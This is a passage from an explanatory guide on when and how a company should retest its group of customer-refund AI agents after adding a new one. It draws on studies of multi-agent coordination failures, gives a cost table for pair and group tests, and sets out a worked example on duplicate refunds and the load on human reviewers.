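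The refund agents divide their work differently, since each takes its own customers. They are more like the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which serve different people but share a resource. In one of the paper's four simulated settings, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, even though the agents could message one another. A single agent that served everyone achieved 64%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

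The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action was also lower in larger groups, falling from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. Groups of different sizes worked on different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole difference.

Neither experiment added one agent to a working group and measured the change, so they support retesting the group only by inference. Two other studies strengthen the case by showing effects that tests of individual agents would miss. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a routing tip. When the researchers added a warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by being the only one to switch.

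In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared capacity for up to eight jobs. The experiment used the same 216 prompts, each containing a number, in two arrangements. In one, all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in the other their numbers differed. With the model Sol, 160 agents chose the first option when the numbers matched and 158 when they differed, so a tester who looked only at individual choices would have found almost no difference. But no group with a common number completed all eight jobs, while nine of the 24 groups with different numbers did.

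### What a group retest costs

A group of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so adding a 13th agent creates 12 new pairs and raises the total from 66 to 78. The table shows the number of agent runs if the company repeats each test 299 times, which is enough to support a claim of fewer than 1% failures. One run of a pair counts as two agent runs.

| Test | Combinations | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 13 with one existing agent | 1 | 598 |
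| Agent 13 with each of the 12 | 12 | 7,176 |
| Every pair among the 13 | 78 | 46,644 |
| All 13 agents together | 1 | 3,887 |

By this count, testing the whole group takes about half as many agent runs as testing the 12 new pairs, and it is the only test in the table that can reveal crowding. But a run with many agents may use more tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) per agent because the agents read one another's messages. Paliskara and colleagues needed about 3.4 billion tokens to run an Opus 5 team once through each of 74 scenarios, or about 46 million per scenario. At that rate, 299 repeats of one scenario would take almost 14 billion.

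A group test can also miss a fault in how two particular agents interact. For example, agents 4 and 13 may never handle the same order in a run unless the testers arrange it.

### Which interactions to retest

Agents with the same model, prompt, tools, permissions and connections can count as one type. All 12 existing refund agents share a baseline, so a test of agent 13 with one of them can stand in for the other 11. The company should then retest a pair of types if at least one of these conditions holds:

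1. Both can change the same record or draw on the same limited resource.
2. One receives the other's messages, files or delegated tasks.
3. Together they hold data and tools that the company wouldn't allow one agent to combine.

If the first condition holds for more than two agents, the company should also test the whole group at its highest expected load. This applies even to an exact copy of an existing agent, because a copy still adds load. A new agent that meets none of the conditions needs no group test. If it later gains a connection or a tool, the company should check the conditions again.

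The results should include outcomes for the whole group, such as duplicate refunds and complaints that no agent took up. If the test finds a fault, the company has to try the remedy on its own agents, because remedies don't transfer well from one setting to another. A lead agent helped in the shared-budget setting of Paliskara and colleagues, but not when agents placed group orders and bookings. In the latter setting, 47% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when only the lead could check out, about the same as the 46% that succeeded when they were run again without changes. When software blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded.

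Agent 13 meets the first condition in several ways. A customer might complain once in English and once in Spanish, so the testers should send the same order to agents 4 and 13 within a few seconds and confirm that only one refund goes through. All 13 agents also share three reviewers, who can handle 180 escalated cases a day, just enough for 12 agents that escalate 4.5% of their actions. Adding agent 13 raises the daily total to about 4,333 actions and 195 cases, so the backlog grows by 15 cases a day even if agent 13 makes no mistakes. The company would have to cut unnecessary escalations or add review time before moving agent 13 to full operation.
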